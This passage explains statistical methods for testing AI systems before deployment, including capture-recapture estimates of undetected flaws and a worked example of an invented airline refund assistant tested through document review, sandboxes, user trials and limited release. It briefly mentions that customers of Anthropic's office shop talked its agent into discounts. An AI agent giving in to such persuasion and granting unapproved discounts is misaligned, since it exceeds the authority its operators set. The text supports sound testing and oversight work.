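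With such small numbers, the estimate is uncertain. Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues (2026), in *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, describe a version by Chapman that corrects most of the bias in small samples, and a formula for its variance:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Var(N) = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

For the same study, the estimated total, N, is about 44.3 and the variance is about 13.3, so the standard deviation is about 3.65. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 44.3 ± 1.96 × 3.65, or 37 to 51. The total can't be below the 39 problems already found, so the two methods may have missed between 0 and 12 problems. This range may be too narrow, because such intervals can be unreliable when the lists share few items.

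### When the methods aren't independent

The estimate can be badly wrong if finding a flaw with one method changes the chance of finding it with the other. Suppose a system has 60 flaws, and each method finds 27 of them on average:

| What each method finds | Average number on both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find 80% of the same 30 obvious flaws and 10% of the other 30 | 19.5 | 37 | 60 |
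| Each finds 80% of a different 30 flaws and 10% of the rest | 4.8 | 152 | 60 |

In the first row, the methods are positively dependent. Both find the same obvious flaws, and the large overlap makes it seem that few flaws remain undetected. In the second row, the dependence is negative, so the overlap is small and many flaws seem to remain.

Fu and colleagues' study may contain both kinds of dependence. Inspectors and users worked from the same scenarios, which probably increased the overlap between their findings and made the estimate too low. But if inspectors are better at finding skill-based and rule-based problems and user testing is better at finding knowledge-based ones, that difference is a reason to combine the methods, but it also reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

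An assessor can check how much this matters with the odds ratio, α, which El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, use to derive the estimate. It compares the odds that the second method finds a flaw when the first has found it with the odds when the first has missed it. The number of flaws missed by both is then:

missed by both = α × (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m

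If the two methods find problems independently, α = 1, and the estimate for Fu and colleagues' study is that both methods missed 5.6 problems. The estimate would be about 17 if α were 3, and about two if α were 1/3.

Two lists aren't enough to estimate α. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that estimate unreported cases of disease, recommends using at least three sources. According to the review, hospital records and other registers may be positively dependent because the same doctors often report to both. For an AI system, customer complaints could be a third list.

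El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects. When two able inspectors looked for defects that were all easy to see, the median estimate from Chapman's version was exactly right. When 20 of the defects were hard to see, the median was 53 per cent too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no capture-recapture model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

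An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a company that repeats an inspection if it found less than 57 per cent of the defects. The inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, but the model estimates a total of only 24. The company therefore calculates that they found 83 per cent instead of the true 67 per cent. Both figures are above 57 per cent, so it correctly decides not to repeat the inspection. If the inspectors had found only 14 defects, the same estimate would have led the company to pass a document that it should have inspected again.

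Errors in the lists also change the estimate of missed problems. If 13 of the problems that only Fu and colleagues' inspectors reported were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 5.6 to 1.6. If the researchers had failed to recognise four of the 16 matches, the estimate would have risen to 16.5.

The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither method could find. If neither the audit nor the trial includes a database timeout, a double refund caused by one will be missing from both methods' lists and from the estimated total. A high estimate is therefore a reason to keep looking, but a low one does not prove that the system is ready.

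### Which method to use first

Fu and colleagues recommend doing inspection and repairs before user testing. This order keeps simple faults from distracting the users, which matters most in long tasks. If a misleading button stops half the participants at step 2, only the other half can reveal a misunderstanding at step 5.

The same order makes sense for most AI systems. Trials are expensive, and a participant who runs into an error wastes part of one if a reader could have corrected that error beforehand. Trials can also harm outsiders, so assessors should first remove the dangers they can find on paper or in a closed test.

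The argument for reversing the order is that auditors can only check for flaws they have thought of. When nobody yet knows how people will use a new system, auditors with a long checklist may spend most of their effort on the wrong problems. In Anthropic's office shop, for example, it took real customers to reveal that people could talk the agent into discounts. After reading a few such conversations, an auditor would know to check who can approve a discount and could write fixed tests in which customers try to persuade the agent.

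Human Factors International describes no experiment that compared the two orders. For an unfamiliar system, a sensible compromise is a brief safety review, then an exploratory trial with five to ten people, then the full audit. A larger trial can come after the repairs.

Fixing problems between the two stages makes the two-list estimate unusable. If developers fix all 34 problems the inspectors found, a later user test can't find any of them again, and the overlap falls to zero. An assessor who wants the estimate needs to apply both methods separately to the same version and keep each team from seeing the other's list until both have finished.

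### A refund assistant for an airline

In an invented example, an airline wants an AI assistant to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. The assistant can read bookings and pay up to £200, but staff must approve larger sums. The refund policy is well known, so the airline starts with the documents.

| Possible flaw | Method most likely to find it | Sample | When to stop | Evidence that a reviewer should demand |
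|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions contradict the refund policy | Document review | Every refund rule, read separately by two people | They have settled every disagreement and corrected the text | Both original lists and the corrected instructions |
| The assistant misapplies a known rule | Fixed test | 600 requests that don't share templates | A fresh set produces no wrong decision | Raw answers, scoring rules and the results of earlier sets |
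| The assistant mixes up two bookings | Sandbox | 60 tasks, five attempts at each | A fresh set produces no undue payment | Full logs of all failed runs and 50 successful ones |
| A timeout leads to a double payment | Sandbox with forced timeouts | 100 timeouts during payment | No double payment occurs | Payment records, and proof that the timeouts happened |
| Customers misunderstand the reply | Trial with users | Groups of 20 customers | A group reveals no new severe problem | Recordings, interviews and a description of the participants |
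| A failure is rare or appears late | Limited release | 3,000 requests, each followed for 60 days | Pause at the first severe failure; expand only after the last 60 days | Complaints, disputed payments and a record of every change |

The two reviewers find 12 and 10 flaws in the documents, eight of them the same. One flaw is that the instructions say the cheapest tickets are never refundable, but the policy allows a refund if the airline cancels the flight. Together the reviewers have found 14 flaws, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The true total may be higher because both reviewers used the same checklist and because the estimate covers only flaws that a reader could notice.

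If the assistant makes no mistakes in a fixed test of 600 independent requests, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at 0.5 per cent for similar requests. This limit is misleading if the airline keeps making ineffective repairs and testing new sets until one comes out clean. With a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, each set has about a 5 per cent chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean set in ten is 40 per cent. The reviewer should therefore ask for all ten results.

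The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem by calculating an upper limit on the probability of a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The limit remains valid whenever they stop testing. In the paper's experiments, it held at least 95 per cent of the time, as intended. But someone has to decide which failures are of the same kind, and one experiment used a language model to do this.

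The 300 sandbox attempts at handling two bookings come from only 60 tasks, so they may not be independent. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate could therefore be as high as 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Forcing timeouts makes a rare flaw much easier to find. If 100 forced timeouts produce no double payment, the upper limit on the rate of double payments is 3 per cent of timeouts. If the airline's records show that one request in 500 times out, double payments should affect at most 6 in every 100,000 requests (0.03 × 0.002). The airline would need to watch about 50,000 ordinary requests without seeing a double payment to establish the same limit.

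**Users.** Seven of the 20 customers in the first group take "refund approved" to mean the money is already in their account. When they don't find it there, three say they would ask their bank to reverse the original payment, which could refund them twice. This is a knowledge-based problem, and the airline fixes it by stating when the money will arrive.

A second group reveals no new severe problem. However, a test with only 20 people could still miss a problem that affects up to 14 per cent of customers. The airline can reasonably move on if the limited release has safeguards that would contain such a problem.

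**Limited release.** The assistant now handles 50 real requests a day, so 3,000 requests take 60 days. The airline then waits another 60 days in case the last customers dispute their payments.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend requiring stricter approval for riskier actions and checking that human reviewers catch errors planted among their cases. The airline adds 40 wrong refunds of more than £200 to the requests awaiting staff approval, and blocks payment of those 40. Staff catch only 22 of them. The airline gives staff more time and shows them the relevant rule beside each request, then repeats the check with new errors before it expands the release.

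If the 3,000 requests produce no severe failure, the upper limit on the rate of severe failures is 0.1 per cent, which could still mean one a day at full volume. The airline may accept making one payment of up to £200 a day that it doesn't owe, but it would not accept sending one passenger's passport details to another every day.

Suppose the airline would tolerate that second failure at most once a year, or once in 365,000 requests. It would need about 1.1 million requests without a failure to show that the rate was low enough, far more than any reasonable trial could provide. The airline should instead remove the assistant's access to passport details. A reviewer can confirm the removal by reading the permission settings and trying to retrieve a test passenger's details through the assistant's account.
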